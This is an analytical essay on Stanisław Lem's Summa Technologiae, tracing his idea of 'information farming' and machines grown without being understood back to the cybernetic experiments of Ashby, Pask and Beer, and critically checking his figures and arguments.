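# Stanisław Lem on breeding information, and machines that work without being understood

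## Lem's Summa Technologiae and the problem it set

*Summa Technologiae* is a treatise on the future of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), published in 1964 by the Kraków house Wydawnictwo Literackie. Most readers outside Poland know Lem for his novel *Solaris* (1961) and the film adaptations by Andrei Tarkovsky and Steven Soderbergh. The treatise's title imitates that of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and its chapters range from extraterrestrial civilizations to artificial worlds and the redesign of the human body. Lem proposed that people might grow knowledge, and machines too complex for anyone to design, by producing many variants and keeping the ones that work. He thought such machines would work even though nobody, including their makers, understood how.

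Lem called the growing of knowledge *hodowla informacji*, a heading in the seventh chapter according to the table of contents given by the Polish bookseller Woblink. Joanna Zylinska, who translated the book, renders it as "information farming". The Polish noun is broader and covers breeding dogs, rearing pigs and culturing bacteria. "Farming" keeps the sense of rearing and cultivation but loses most of the sense of breeding, which matters because the idea depends on choosing which individuals have descendants.

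The University of Minnesota Press published Zylinska's translation, the first complete one in English, in 2013. She worked from the 1974 edition. Lem had made changes for that edition and for the 1967 one, so a given sentence in the English may not date from 1964. (Sources number the editions differently. Zylinska calls the 1974 text the fourth edition, while Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, gives that number to a Lublin printing of 1984.) Lem made modest claims for the book as prophecy. In a comment reproduced on FoAM's *Summa Technologiae* page, he said he had written about what could happen, and he compared the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not expect every reader to climb every peak.

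Lem drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in 1948. Cyberneticists described nerve circuits, factories and economies alike in terms of inputs, outputs and feedback. Lem adopted this vocabulary with enthusiasm but had no patience with the debate about whether engineers could build an artificial human mind. He thought they probably could, but that nobody would bother. He was interested instead in the prospect of building systems of any complexity, since brains and societies do not follow from a few simple laws the way a planet's motion does.

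### The vocabulary

A black box is a device whose users know only what goes in and what comes out. A lift is a black box to most of its passengers, who press a button and arrive at a floor, but not to the engineer who services it. Lem was interested in devices that would be black boxes to everyone.

A regulator keeps another system within wanted limits by responding to disturbances, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating in a cold room. Lem was thinking of larger regulators that could run a factory, coordinate transport or treat an illness. He held that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, a principle the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had given mathematical form. Much of what Lem wanted follows from this principle, because if the regulator of an economy has to be about as complex as the economy, it is hard to see how anyone could design it.

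Breeders get round the lack of a plan by variation and selection: they produce many differing candidates and keep those that pass a test. A gardener who sows a hundred seedlings, lets the frost kill most of them and takes seed from the survivors will end up with hardier plants, and needs no theory of frost resistance to get there. The seed carries the genotype, the inherited instructions. The plant that grows from it is the phenotype. Frost acts on the plant, but only the instructions pass to the next generation. Lem illustrates the relation with a riddle for an engineer. There is a device of eight trillion parts, and the formula that built it fits into a space a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The engineer replies that this is impossible, and Lem reveals that he was talking about a human being and the head of a sperm cell. (Strictly, the sperm carries half the formula and the egg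 the rest.)

Lem used "algorithm" to mean a step-by-step prescription, written in advance, that lets its owner predict every later stage of a process. An engineer's plan for a bridge is one example. The plan can fail if the bridge meets a load the designer left out of the calculation, but within its limits the builder can use it to predict the result of each step. Lem denied that brains and societies have algorithms in this sense, since a society facing the same situation twice may act differently the second time. Programmers today use the word for any definite procedure, including one that alters candidates at random and keeps the best. Such a procedure specifies how the search runs but not what it will find, so the result has no algorithm in Lem's sense, even though a computer found it by following an algorithm in the programmers' sense.

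### Three kinds of understanding

When people say that nobody understands a machine, they can mean that nobody knows how it was made, that nobody can predict what it will do, or that nobody knows how it works. People often confuse these claims, but one can easily be true without the others.

For centuries, brewers made beer and could predict fairly well how a batch would turn out without knowing that living cells were turning the sugar into alcohol. Babylonian astronomers used arithmetical cycles to predict eclipses, though they could not cause them and had no physical explanation of the Moon's motion. Meteorologists know a good deal about how the atmosphere works but cannot say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now.

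Lem does not draw these distinctions, and his description of the black box does not fit them neatly. He writes that the designer of a very complex box will not know the mathematical function that connects its inputs with its outputs. Taken strictly, that rules out exact prediction as well as knowledge of the mechanism. Yet he also requires that given inputs go with given outputs, because otherwise the box would be useless as a regulator. He probably expected its users to be able to predict its behavior roughly, well enough for practical purposes. His examples of a black box's operating principle are "centipedes walk" and "cats catch mice", which are reliable enough statements with no formula behind them. The box's makers would know the procedure they used to grow it but would have no drawing of the result.

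### The megabyte bomb

Lem's argument for acquiring knowledge or machines in this way begins with a forecast about science. He took the figures largely from the historian Derek de Solla Price, whose *Science Since Babylon* (1961) he names in a note. Price had found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since the seventeenth century. In a passage quoted on The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon* page, he pointed out that this is a factor of ten in fifty years and a factor of a million in three hundred. Exponential growth like this stops when resources run out, as it does within hours for bacteria on a dish.

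Lem restated the matter in terms of information theory. Any one channel can carry only a limited amount of information. Science is a channel between a civilization and the world, and its capacity depends on how many scientists there are. To widen it, a civilization connects further channels in parallel, which is to say that it recruits. But the recruits produce new information, which someone then has to take in and follow up, and so the civilization must recruit again. This is positive feedback, and it stops when there is nobody left to recruit. Lem called that point the "information barrier" or the "megabyte bomb". (In Polish it is *bomba megabitowa*, a megabit bomb, so the translation has made it eight times larger. Lem was fond enough of the phrase to use it again in 1999, as Sugiera, in *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej I*, recounts, for a volume of his columns from a computer magazine.)

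Running out of people would matter less if each scientist found as much as before. According to Lem the number of scientists doubles every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty. Write *N* for scientists, *D* for discoveries and *t* for years:

*N* ∝ 2^(*t*/10), *D* ∝ 2^(*t*/30), so *D* ∝ *N*^(1/3) and *D*/*N* ∝ 2^(−*t*/15).

In thirty years, then, eight times as many scientists make twice as many discoveries, and the yield per scientist halves every fifteen years. If the relation holds, discovery can keep growing only as long as recruitment grows three times as fast. Price's own estimate was milder. According to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books, really good science doubles every twenty years. Combined with Lem's figure for scientists, that would mean four times the people for twice the results.

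Lem thought a civilization could not simply plan better and put its scientists where they are most useful, because nobody can tell in advance which research will produce results. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which buying every ticket wins every prize but buying half may win none. This is wrong as probability, because a random half of the tickets would contain about five hundred prizes, and the chance of its containing none is roughly one in 2^1000. The comparison works only if the prizes come in clusters, so that dropping a whole field from the budget may lose a large share of them. That is plausible for science, and it seems to be what Lem meant, since he was worried about governments choosing between areas of research. He complained that rocketry and atomic physics were already drawing experts away from everything else.

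A second comparison in the same pages matters more for his proposal. Lem says discoveries are like mutations in a genotype, because most are accidental and only a small part of them are valuable. On this view, science already works by something like variation and selection, and people supply the variants at great expense.

### Checking the figures

Lem put the number of journals in his day at about 100,000 and expected a million by 2000, which is too high. If the number doubles every 15 years, the 36 years from 1964 to 2000 allow 2.4 doublings, which multiplies 100,000 by 5.3 and gives about 530,000. The total would not reach a million until around 2014. Perhaps he applied Price's tenfold growth in fifty years to a shorter period. If he revised the passage after 1964, the later starting date would make the gap wider.

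The starting figure was too high as well. Price wrote in 1963 that scientists had founded some 50,000 periodicals, of which 30,000 were still appearing, a passage quoted in Garfield's *In Truth, The 'Flood' Of Scientific Literature Is Only A Myth* (1991). Price's well-known graph is easy to misread because it plots journals founded, not journals still appearing, as Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* page points out. Thirty thousand journals, doubling on schedule, would have become some 165,000 by 2000. Later counts were far lower. Mabe (2003), in *The growth and number of journals*, found a minimum of 10,000, which he thought almost certainly too low, and Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2011) cites an estimate of just over 23,000 for 2006. Wider definitions give higher counts. *58,000 Journals and Counting* (2026) reports that many on a single publishing platform, Open Journal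 Systems, in 2025.

His forecast about people was less accurate. Lem wrote that, at the current pace, every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Fifty years is five doublings, a factor of 32, so a hundred million of the world's 3.3 billion people would already have had to be scientists. Some forty years later, Mabe cited UNESCO surveys that found five or six million researchers. Price had been more careful and placed that absurd result a couple of centuries away.

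The number of journals is a poor measure of how much scientists have to absorb. Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, found that more than 80 percent of the citations in such indexes went to fewer than a thousand journals. He concluded that researchers need good filters and need not fear being overwhelmed. This is a fair reply to people worried about how much there is to read, but a weaker one to Lem, who worried mainly about the research that nobody would be free to do.

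Papers are a better measure, and their number has kept growing at about the pace Price described. Infostory cites an estimate of 1.35 million articles for 2006. For 2025, STM's *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* reports nearly two million articles in gold open access, which publishers make free to read at once. It puts these at 44 percent of world output, so the total must be about four and a half million. The two counts differ slightly in coverage (STM, a publishers' association, includes conference papers), but taken at face value they imply a doubling every eleven years.

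*Is More Science Really Less Science?* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls Price's prediction of an imminent plateau strikingly false. It attributes the growth to the worldwide spread of universities, which trained researchers and gave them somewhere to work. In Lem's terms, this added more parallel channels, and he expected such additions to continue until no more people were available. He expected the curve to bend in thirty to seventy years, a period that runs to 2034 even when counted from 1964.

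Scholars disagree about whether each researcher now discovers less. Some commentators have taken several large studies, including Bloom and colleagues (2020) and Park and colleagues (2023), as evidence that new ideas are getting rarer and papers less disruptive. Baker and colleagues list these studies but reject that reading, arguing that the scale and specialization of science sustain its quality. Their evidence includes a rising number of papers and stable citation patterns. This evidence would have done little to persuade Lem, who counted publications and discoveries separately and thought the dissertations in university archives almost wholly useless. His proposal depends more on the decline in discoveries per researcher than on any other part of his forecast.

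### Ways out

Lem treated the crisis as a game between a civilization and Nature that can end in three ways. The civilization loses if it gives up one field after another and becomes a specialist, like an animal species adapted to one habitat. The game is a draw if the civilization shuts itself inside an artificial world and stops needing new information from outside. To win, it must find a way to widen the channel without limit.

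Lem thought an army of artificial scientists would not be enough. It would continue the old strategy with machines in place of people, and because their number cannot grow forever, it would only postpone the crisis. Ending the crisis would require getting information out of Nature "without going through the brain, no matter if human or electronic". He admitted that this sounded like make-believe, but pointed out that the hereditary material of living things had been accumulating information for billions of years before any brain existed. The information farm was to do the same on purpose, with material carriers of information that would develop and undergo selection until they embodied a theory.

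## Machines grown instead of designed in the 1950s

Lem's predecessors included a handful of cyberneticists, most of them British, who set out in the 1950s to obtain machines without first designing them. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, worked out how a search through random possibilities could replace a design. Gordon Pask, an inventor of teaching machines, and Stafford Beer, who ran a research group at the company United Steel, looked for physical materials in which such a search could take place. Beer presented his plans in June 1960 at a symposium on self-organization at Allerton Park in Illinois. Lem seems to have relied on its proceedings, which also contain two papers he cites, Pask's "A Proposed Evolutionary Model" and "An Approach to Automatic Theory Formation" by the computer scientist Saul Amarel. The term "self-organizing" was also new. Its first sustained use in print, according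 to the annotated bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, was in a paper Ashby wrote in 1947.

### Intelligence as selection

Ashby's essay "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956) proposed a machine that would amplify thinking as engines amplify muscle power. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news item about the essay, compared the machine to a bulldozer. Lem, who credits Ashby with the first realistic proposal of this kind, reasons that if a machine can make a worker a hundred times stronger, an equally good amplifier would raise an average IQ of 100 to 10,000. That figure means little, because IQ measures where someone stands in a population. With the usual 15 points to the standard deviation, 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average.

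Ashby instead measured intelligence by the power to select. On his account, solving a problem means picking the right answer out of a large number of possible ones, and a more intelligent device can make larger selections. The possible answers are very easy to produce. TIME quotes his remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers", and his essay gives air as a source of such sequences. A molecule that turns left or right at each collision produces a string of binary digits. Ashby calculated that the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation cos² *x* + sin² *x* = 1, in some fixed code, more than a hundred thousand times a second.

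Longer formulas are rarer, but they turn up too. The binomial theorem,

(*a* + *b*)^*n* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *a*^(*n*−*k*) *b*^*k*,

takes 25 symbols when typed on one line. In an alphabet of 32 symbols each one needs five binary digits, so the theorem is one of 2^125 possible messages, or about 4 × 10^37. A room of 50 cubic metres holds some 10^27 molecules, each of which collides about seven billion times a second. Together they produce roughly 7 × 10^34 messages of 125 digits every second, and the binomial theorem appears about once every ten minutes. Nobody has ever learned it this way, because the air produces some 4 × 10^37 other messages in the meantime and someone would have to recognize the right one.

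Selection can be measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer that halves the field supplies one bit, so choosing one of *N* candidates takes log₂ *N* such answers. Suppose the regulator of a steel mill has 20 switches, each either up or down. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to set them, so 20 such answers are enough to single out one. Tossing a coin 20 times generates a candidate in a minute, but testing it means running the mill on that setting for, say, a day. If only one setting works and each test shows only whether the whole setting is right, the search will take about 524,000 days on average, or more than 1,400 years. If each test instead shows whether one particular switch is right, regardless of the others, it supplies a full bit, and the search takes 20 days.

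Ashby had already built a machine, the homeostat, that searched by trial and error. Pickering describes its mechanism in the chapter *Stafford Beer* of *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010). Each unit had to keep one electrical quantity within limits. When it strayed outside them, a relay tripped and a rotary switch moved to a new position, which changed the circuit's resistance. This continued until the switch reached a position that kept the quantity within its limits. Ashby connected four units with 25 switch positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations, or 18.6 bits. The assembly could find a workable combination in reasonable time because many combinations worked.

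The intelligence amplifier was to be a much larger machine of the same sort. Its owner would set limits for an economy, for example, and the machine would go through its own possible states until it found one that kept the economy within them. A small selection by the owner would thus produce a much larger one by the machine. The machine would have to work by trial and error, however, and trials on an economy are slow and do damage when they fail.

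### The law of requisite variety

Lem's principle that only a complex regulator can cope with a complex system comes from a theorem about counting. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called it the law of requisite variety, "variety" being the number of different states a thing can take. Let *D* be the number of disturbances that may strike a system and *R* the number of responses open to its regulator. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then turn only one disturbance into a given outcome, so *R* responses can bring at most *R* disturbances to that outcome. The number of outcomes *O* that the regulator has to put up with is therefore at least *D*/*R*, or, in bits,

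log₂ *O* ≥ log₂ *D* − log₂ *R*.

A regulator with four responses that faces twelve disturbances can reduce the number of outcomes to three at best. It would need twelve responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

The law concerns the number of disturbances that call for different responses, not the number of parts in the system. A thermostat can handle endless kinds of weather with two responses, because all weather calls for either heating or no heating and any temperature within a degree or two will do. The regulator of an economy could likewise be much simpler than the economy if its owners accepted a wide enough range of outcomes. The law also gives only a minimum. Variety alone is not enough for regulation, since a television tuned to an empty channel displays enormous variety without regulating anything.

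Beer concluded from this that he should start with a material that already had plenty of variety, which is laborious to build but abundant in nature, and then constrain it. He called this material a "fabric". Bird and Di Paolo recount in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that he ruled out electronics from the start because someone has to specify what every part of an electronic circuit does, which limits what the circuit can do.

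### Pask's ear

Pask had some success with ordinary parts. His keyboard trainer SAKI, made of capacitors and valves, taught people to operate card punches. It timed the trainee's response to each character, then presented the easy ones faster and with fainter hints. Pask treated the trainee as a black box and built in no theory of how people learn to type. Bird and Di Paolo give a conservative estimate that SAKI cut training time by 30 to 50 percent, and the distributor sold or leased fifty machines. Pask had chosen SAKI's keys, lights and timers himself, but he also wanted to make a machine whose parts would acquire their functions as it grew.

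For this he used a dish of ferrous sulphate solution containing small platinum electrodes, connected to a supply with a limited current. Iron comes out of the solution at the more negative electrodes and forms threads along the paths where most current flows. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it draws more current and keeps growing, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. Growing threads put out fine branches in many directions. Most of these dissolve, and the one on the path of greatest current remains. This is a kind of variation and selection, but it happens in a single dish, without separate individuals or a genotype.

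The dish kept traces of its history. When Pask redistributed the current, a new network slowly formed. When he restored the old distribution, the old network tended to grow back, and it did so more quickly if it had been stable for a long time. The threads also grew over barriers he put in their way. One night in 1956 or 1957, he and Beer cut pieces out of the threads and watched the gaps move from one electrode towards the other until they closed.

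Pask then suggested a harder test of whether the dish could come to respond to sound, although nobody had given it a sensor. The two men hung a microphone out of a window over Baker Street in London to pick up the early traffic, and rewarded the dish with extra current. Beer later recalled that Pask studied the cell and said, "It's growing an ear." The extra current allowed more growth without specifying what to build, and any structure that happened to bring in more current grew further.

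In later trials, Pask grew a network that responded to a 50-hertz tone and, after further training, distinguished it from a 100-hertz tone. He said the training took about half a day. According to Bird and Di Paolo, he used the same method to grow one network that detected magnetism and another that detected differences in acidity.

How the ear worked remains unclear. Pask thought that fine fibres in a gap in the threads resonated with the tone, but he gave only a qualitative description. Beer's account of the first night dates from 2001, more than forty years later, and he could not remember exactly how they had delivered the reward. The frequencies are also a reason for caution, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz, and a power supply that converts it to direct current leaves a ripple at 100. Electrodes in a dish could pick up either frequency through the wiring, without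 any sound. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to silence the tone, leave everything else switched on, and see whether the response disappeared. If the response persisted, Pask would still have grown a detector he had not designed, but he would have been wrong about what it detected.

In *The Natural History of Networks*, Pask (1960) drew on such work to argue that anyone who wants to use a network's capacity to organize itself has to look at it as a natural historian would. He used "network" to mean any set of connected, measurably active physical things, and his examples included a marsh and a colony of micro-organisms.

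### Beer's water fleas and ponds

Beer tried to put creatures of this sort in charge of a steel mill. Pickering describes the plan Beer presented at Allerton Park for a "cybernetic factory" that would adapt to its market with no human intervention. At the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods, Beer's team gathered nineteen kinds of figures, from tons bought to tons requested. Every day they reduced these to twelve measures, six of the company and six of its surroundings, which were to serve as the factory's senses. Another device would turn decisions into instructions for the plant. Beer wanted an artificial brain, the "U-machine", to connect the two and keep rearranging itself until company and market were both in an acceptable state. The mill's managers did the U-machine's job while he looked for something to build it from.

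Beer began with *Daphnia*, the water flea, a freshwater crustacean a few millimetres long. He put iron filings into the tank along with dead leaves, and the animals swallowed enough iron to respond to a magnetic field. Electromagnets would carry information about the outside world into the tank, and changes in the colony's electrical properties would be the output. But the animals did not eat all the filings. The rest built up in the water as a suspension of tiny magnets, and any organization that had begun to form broke down.

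Beer next tried *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that swim towards light but turn away when it gets too bright. A lamp provided the input, and a photocell measured how much light the colony absorbed. The cultures were hard to maintain, and the organisms had what Beer called a distressing tendency "to lie doggo". A colleague suggested using an entire ecosystem, so Beer stocked a large tank from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey. It held water fleas, hydras, a leech and many microbes. In 1962 he reported that he occasionally tinkered with it in the middle of the night.

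None of these tanks controlled anything. The organisms adapted to their own circumstances, but Beer found no way to make the state of a steel mill matter to them. Pickering attributes the failure to this lack of coupling, and Bird and Di Paolo add that the feedback from the pond was too ambiguous for control. Beer had also not decided which quantity the U-machine should keep within limits. In terms of the regulator with 20 switches, he had many possible settings but no test for choosing among them. Lem similarly asked whether such a mill should maximize production or profit, and what it should do if people stopped needing steel.

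Beer's experiments are probably the source of an example in *Summa Technologiae*. To show that people can build a device from elements they do not understand, Lem describes an aquarium of ciliates that swallow powdered iron with their food, so that a magnetic field can influence their movements. He adds that someone has done this. The arrangement is very close to Beer's, except that ciliates are single-celled and Beer fed his iron to crustaceans. Beer's other experiment used *Euglena*, which is single-celled but swims with a whip-like flagellum instead of cilia, and he influenced it with light. Lem, or someone he had read, may have confused the two experiments. Lem's next example, an electric current that makes a substance precipitate from a solution and so changes its conductivity, fits Pask's dish. He concedes that such trials had not led to any breakthrough and that many cyberneticists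 did not support them.

The difficulty of reading such devices did not deter Beer. In the discussion at Allerton Park, which Pickering quotes, he said that one of Pask's dishes might in effect be inverting a matrix of order 20,000, at a cost of perhaps ten cents. Nobody could tell what the answer was, but he thought nobody needed to know it as long as they could use it. This is very nearly Lem's position. Beer gave no evidence that any dish was doing such a calculation, and his own tanks had not yet produced a usable answer.

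### Amarel's theories as programs

Amarel proposed using a digital computer to search for theories. In *On the Automatic Formation of a Computer Program which Represents a Theory* (1962), a companion to the paper Lem cites, the observations are pairs of inputs and outputs, and a theory is a program that turns every input into the right output. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, for example, a machine might arrive at "double the number and add one", which also predicts that 4 will give 9.

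Such a machine assembles candidate programs from a stock of elementary operations and tries them on the known pairs. With ten operations and programs ten steps long, there are 10^10 candidates, so picking one takes about 33 bits of information. Testing is much faster here than in a steel mill, because a computer can run a short program in a fraction of a second.

A theory that passes the test may still be false. The formula 2*n* + 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) fits the same three pairs and predicts 15 for the fourth. To choose between the two, the machine needs either another observation or a built-in preference, such as one for shorter programs. Someone also has to supply the elementary operations and decide beforehand what counts as input and output. But a programmer could read the winning program step by step and see why it predicts 9, which nobody could do with the threads in Pask's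 dish.

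## Lem's argument that a working machine need not be understood

Lem did not hold this against the dish. In "The Intelligence Amplifier" and "The Black Box", two consecutive parts of *Summa Technologiae*, he argues that an engineer can build a useful machine without knowing how it works, and that the most ambitious machines will have to come about in this way. He proceeds mostly by example, but the argument amounts to something like this:

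1. A program written in advance caps the intelligence of the machine that runs it, so nobody can design a machine cleverer than the designer.
2. Brains and bodies came about without a plan.
3. People use their brains and bodies without being able to write down how they do it.
4. All that anyone needs from a regulator, or from an intelligence amplifier, is the right output for each input.
5. A builder may therefore aim at results alone.

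Lem uses the cap on programs to rule out the usual method of design, and brains and bodies to show that another method exists.

### Can a program be cleverer than its author?

Lem compares the designer of a superhuman intellect to someone trying to lift himself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight on his feet, because the program "already defines the limits" of the machine's intelligence. This is trivially true in the sense that a machine will not do what its program rules out, but it does not follow that the machine can do only what its programmer could have done. Someone can write down the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who had programmed it. He supplied the rules and a procedure for learning from play, and did not need to know the winning moves.

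Heredity is even harder to reconcile with the strict version, because Lem himself calls the contents of an egg's nucleus a program. If programs capped intelligence in that sense, the egg's program could not have produced anyone able to study genetics. He also writes that a black box contains an "inside program", shortly before denying that anyone can program it with an algorithm. He seems to use "program" both for a procedure and for a plan that fixes every stage in advance. Only a plan imposes the cap, because its author has to know all the stages. His argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that nobody can draw up a plan for a superhuman intellect without a theory of how such an intellect works, and nobody has that theory. This is enough for his purposes, and he says much the same when he remarks that the task looks impossible only if one insists on having the mathematical theory first.

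### What brains and bodies prove

Lem argues that people can construct a system of any complexity without designs or calculations, since "we ourselves are such 'black boxes'". The example proves only that systems as complex as a human being can arise without a plan, given enough time. He acknowledges that time is a problem. Trial and error took billions of years to produce the brain, and he guesses that a technical evolution would take at least hundreds of thousands. His only answer is that engineers will have to try every route, especially the ones closed to biological evolution. He is still optimistic, declaring that "we are halfway there".

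That is optimistic, but it helps to know that a problem has a solution. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, though they didn't show how to build an engine. Another difficulty is that evolution kept whatever reproduced, whether or not it was useful to anyone, while a machine that regulates a railway has to do a particular job. Someone must therefore find a test that favours machines that do that job over machines that merely persist.

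### The jumper, the centipede and the skier

Lem illustrates building without a theory with the example of jumping a ditch. An ordinary engineer will not jump until he has measured local gravity and the strength of his muscles, and has mastered the movements of his limbs and the workings of his cerebellum. An unorthodox technologist simply jumps, and if he lands on the other side he has solved the problem. Lem connects this with how engineers normally build a bridge or a rocket. They build it first on paper and then translate the symbols of the design into physical actions, whereas the jumper skips the paper stage.

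According to Lem, the jumper carries all the mathematics of the jump in his head but cannot write it down. His nerves and muscles work in a wordless chemical and electrical "language". Quite different parts of the brain from those that control the jump would have to translate it into formulas. Lem wants the intelligence amplifier to turn inputs into solutions as the jumper's nerves do, without formalizing anything or putting it into words.

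He also cites a children's rhyme by Jan Brzechwa in which someone asks a centipede how it remembers which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. The centipede thinks it over, finds no answer, can no longer walk, and starves.

In a later chapter Lem gives a more general reason for thinking that written theory is overrated. He says a slalom skier's brain controls far more variables at once than a mathematician's does, because it handles most of them automatically. A mathematician deals with few variables but many successive steps, which Lem calls "logical depth". He sees no reason to be proud of this, and compares mathematical formalism to a fence that a blind person holds while walking. He points out that several heavy bodies attracting one another "solve" a problem that astronomers had been unable to solve, simply by moving. But the planets will not reach their positions for the year 2100 until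 2100, and an answer is useful only if it comes sooner. Astronomers get it sooner by calculating the motion step by step.

The jumper does prove that skill does not require theory. He does not prove that the theory is out of reach, because other people can supply what he cannot. If he takes off at speed *v* and angle *θ*, and lands at the height he started from, he covers a distance

*R* = *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*,

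where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To clear a ditch three metres wide he needs about 5.4 metres per second at 45 degrees, or 6.8 at a more realistic 20. The muscles and nerves are much harder to describe, but physiologists can work on them while the jumper gets on with jumping. A zoologist can likewise film a centipede and write down the order of its legs without upsetting it. Lem passes over this when he says that neither the jumper, nor the amplifier, nor its builder, "nor anyone else" will know how it is done. His examples establish only the jumper's own ignorance.

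These examples also concern using a machine rather than building one. The jumper already has a body, which took ages to evolve, and he spent some years of childhood learning to use it by trial and error. The technologist who wants an intelligence amplifier has no such machine to start with. To argue that one could be built, Lem has to rely on the iron-eating ciliates and the conducting solutions, which had not controlled anything.

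Someone who fails to jump a ditch can climb out and try again. Engineers design bridges on paper first so that their mistakes do little harm. Without that step, they would discover an overloaded beam only when a lorry was on the bridge.

### Wanting only the apples

Lem makes a similar comparison in the chapter that describes the information farm. A scientist wants an algorithm, he writes, whereas a technologist is like a gardener who plants a tree, picks the apples and does not care how the tree made them. Unlike the two men at the ditch, who both wanted to get across but disagreed about the method, the scientist and the gardener want different things. Lem says that scientists regard the gardener's attitude as a sin against the "Laws of Full Knowledge", and he expects them to stop objecting.

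Whether a gardener can reasonably take this attitude depends partly on how he knows that the apples will keep coming. Without a theory, he has only the record of past harvests. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without a failure, its owner can be fairly confident only that it fails less than three times in a thousand. To get the figure below one in a million, the owner would need about three million trials without a failure. That is practical for a machine that sorts letters. If the machine treats patients or runs a power station, most people would want other evidence, most obviously knowledge of the mechanism. The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the trials, so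 a gardener whose trees catch a new disease will want help from someone who knows how trees work.

The owner must also be able to recognize a right answer. Lem asks why our ignorance of how a machine works should matter if it really behaved like an intellect with an IQ of 10,000. The difficulty is knowing whether it really does. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check this by multiplying, so it doesn't matter how Cole found the factors. Nobody can check a thirty-year economic plan that way. The argument for using a machine without understanding it is good when its answers are easy to check, but weakens as checking gets harder.

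Some people also want to know, for its own sake, how the tree does it. Majewski (2018) recounts in *Between an Animal and a Machine* that the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed Lem's book in November 1964 and called him a brilliant ideologist of technocracy, meaning someone convinced that every real human problem has a technological solution. Lem was offended, and replied that he was an ideologist of technology only as much as a person in a dinghy at sea is an ideologist of oars and sails. That is a fair reason to use machines we don't understand if we have no alternative, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost. Lem half admits this in "Linguistic Engineering", the part of the book that follows the information farm. He writes that a philosopher will see the success of knowledge-producing machines as the failure of thinking, and that the designer shares the philosopher's concern but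 not his reservations.

### What society used to know

Lem presents the black box, a device whose structure nobody understands, as the end of a long historical process. People once understood both the use and the structure of their tools, like a hammer or a bow. The division of labour then separated those who use a device from those who operate it and those who understand its design. No living person now understands every device, but Lem holds that society does, because its members' partial knowledge adds up to the whole. With cybernetics, society begins to make devices whose structure it does not understand even collectively.

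This history is oversimplified. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain only in 1971, so when Lem was writing, millions of people took a tablet whose action no one could explain. Farmers had also used horses and apple trees for thousands of years without anyone being able to explain how they worked. With hammers and lifts, however, someone had chosen each part and could say what it was for. A machine that grows has no such designer, which would be new to engineers, though familiar to gardeners.

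Lem also contradicts himself about whether different people's knowledge combines. In the chapter on the information farm, he insists that the brains of scientists do not join into one system. He says that anyone who understands a thing understands it as a whole, and that one person has to formulate the solution because a "choir of scientists" cannot. By that standard, society did not understand an airliner even in 1964. It had thousands of specialists who could each explain one part. This is less than understanding in Lem's stricter sense, but it is very useful, because after a crash investigators can find the person who knows about the part that broke.

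### A language that understands nothing

The argument so far shows that people can do without an explanation. Lem also needs a reason to think that a process without understanding could produce better machines than the ones people design. He gives one in "Linguistic Engineering", where he arranges languages on a scale from those that cause things to those that convey meaning.

Lem starts with the difference between being told something and being hit by something. If somebody shouts "Down!" and he throws himself to the ground, information has moved him, but he could have stayed on his feet. If an encyclopedia falls on him, he has no choice. If somebody shouts "Fly!", he understands but stays where he is. Human language is therefore partly "comprehending" and partly "causal". It can express pain and direct the building of a bridge.

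A purely comprehending language would belong to minds that had no senses, were connected only to one another, and exchanged reports of their inner states. Lem thinks such minds could invent logic and mathematics, but they would have no effect on anything outside. The language of heredity is the opposite extreme. Its "sentences" build organisms without explaining anything. The environment tests these sentences, and each counts as true if its organism survives and false if it dies.

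Lem says that the language of heredity has no general terms. A word like "table" picks out what tables have in common and ignores their differences, whereas each genetic utterance is a recipe for one particular organism. The language also has no words for thoughts or feelings. Yet one such utterance produced the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who worked almost entirely with general terms. The language of heredity therefore builds systems that can handle tasks it cannot state.

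This is the best argument in these chapters, and it resolves the paradox of the man lifting himself by the hair, which depends on the assumption that a maker cannot give a product any ability the maker lacks. Heredity gives children the ability to learn to count, though heredity itself cannot count.

Two of the details need correcting. Heredity does have something that works rather like a general term. In 1995 Walter Gehring's group in Basel switched on a single gene in unusual places in fruit-fly larvae, and the adults had eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. The gene acts as a command to make an eye wherever it is active. This doesn't refute Lem's argument, which requires only that nothing in the process understands the command.

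The genes also depended on society. Lem grants that one individual would never create a language, and that nobody can say how much of a mathematician's talent comes from the reproductive cell and how much from society. He then declares that the environment only brings talent out. But if Poincaré had grown up alone on an island, he would have proved no theorems. He had teachers and some two thousand years of mathematics to build on, all of it produced by people who understood what they were doing. Anyone who hopes to grow a comparable machine will probably have to give it a comparable upbringing.

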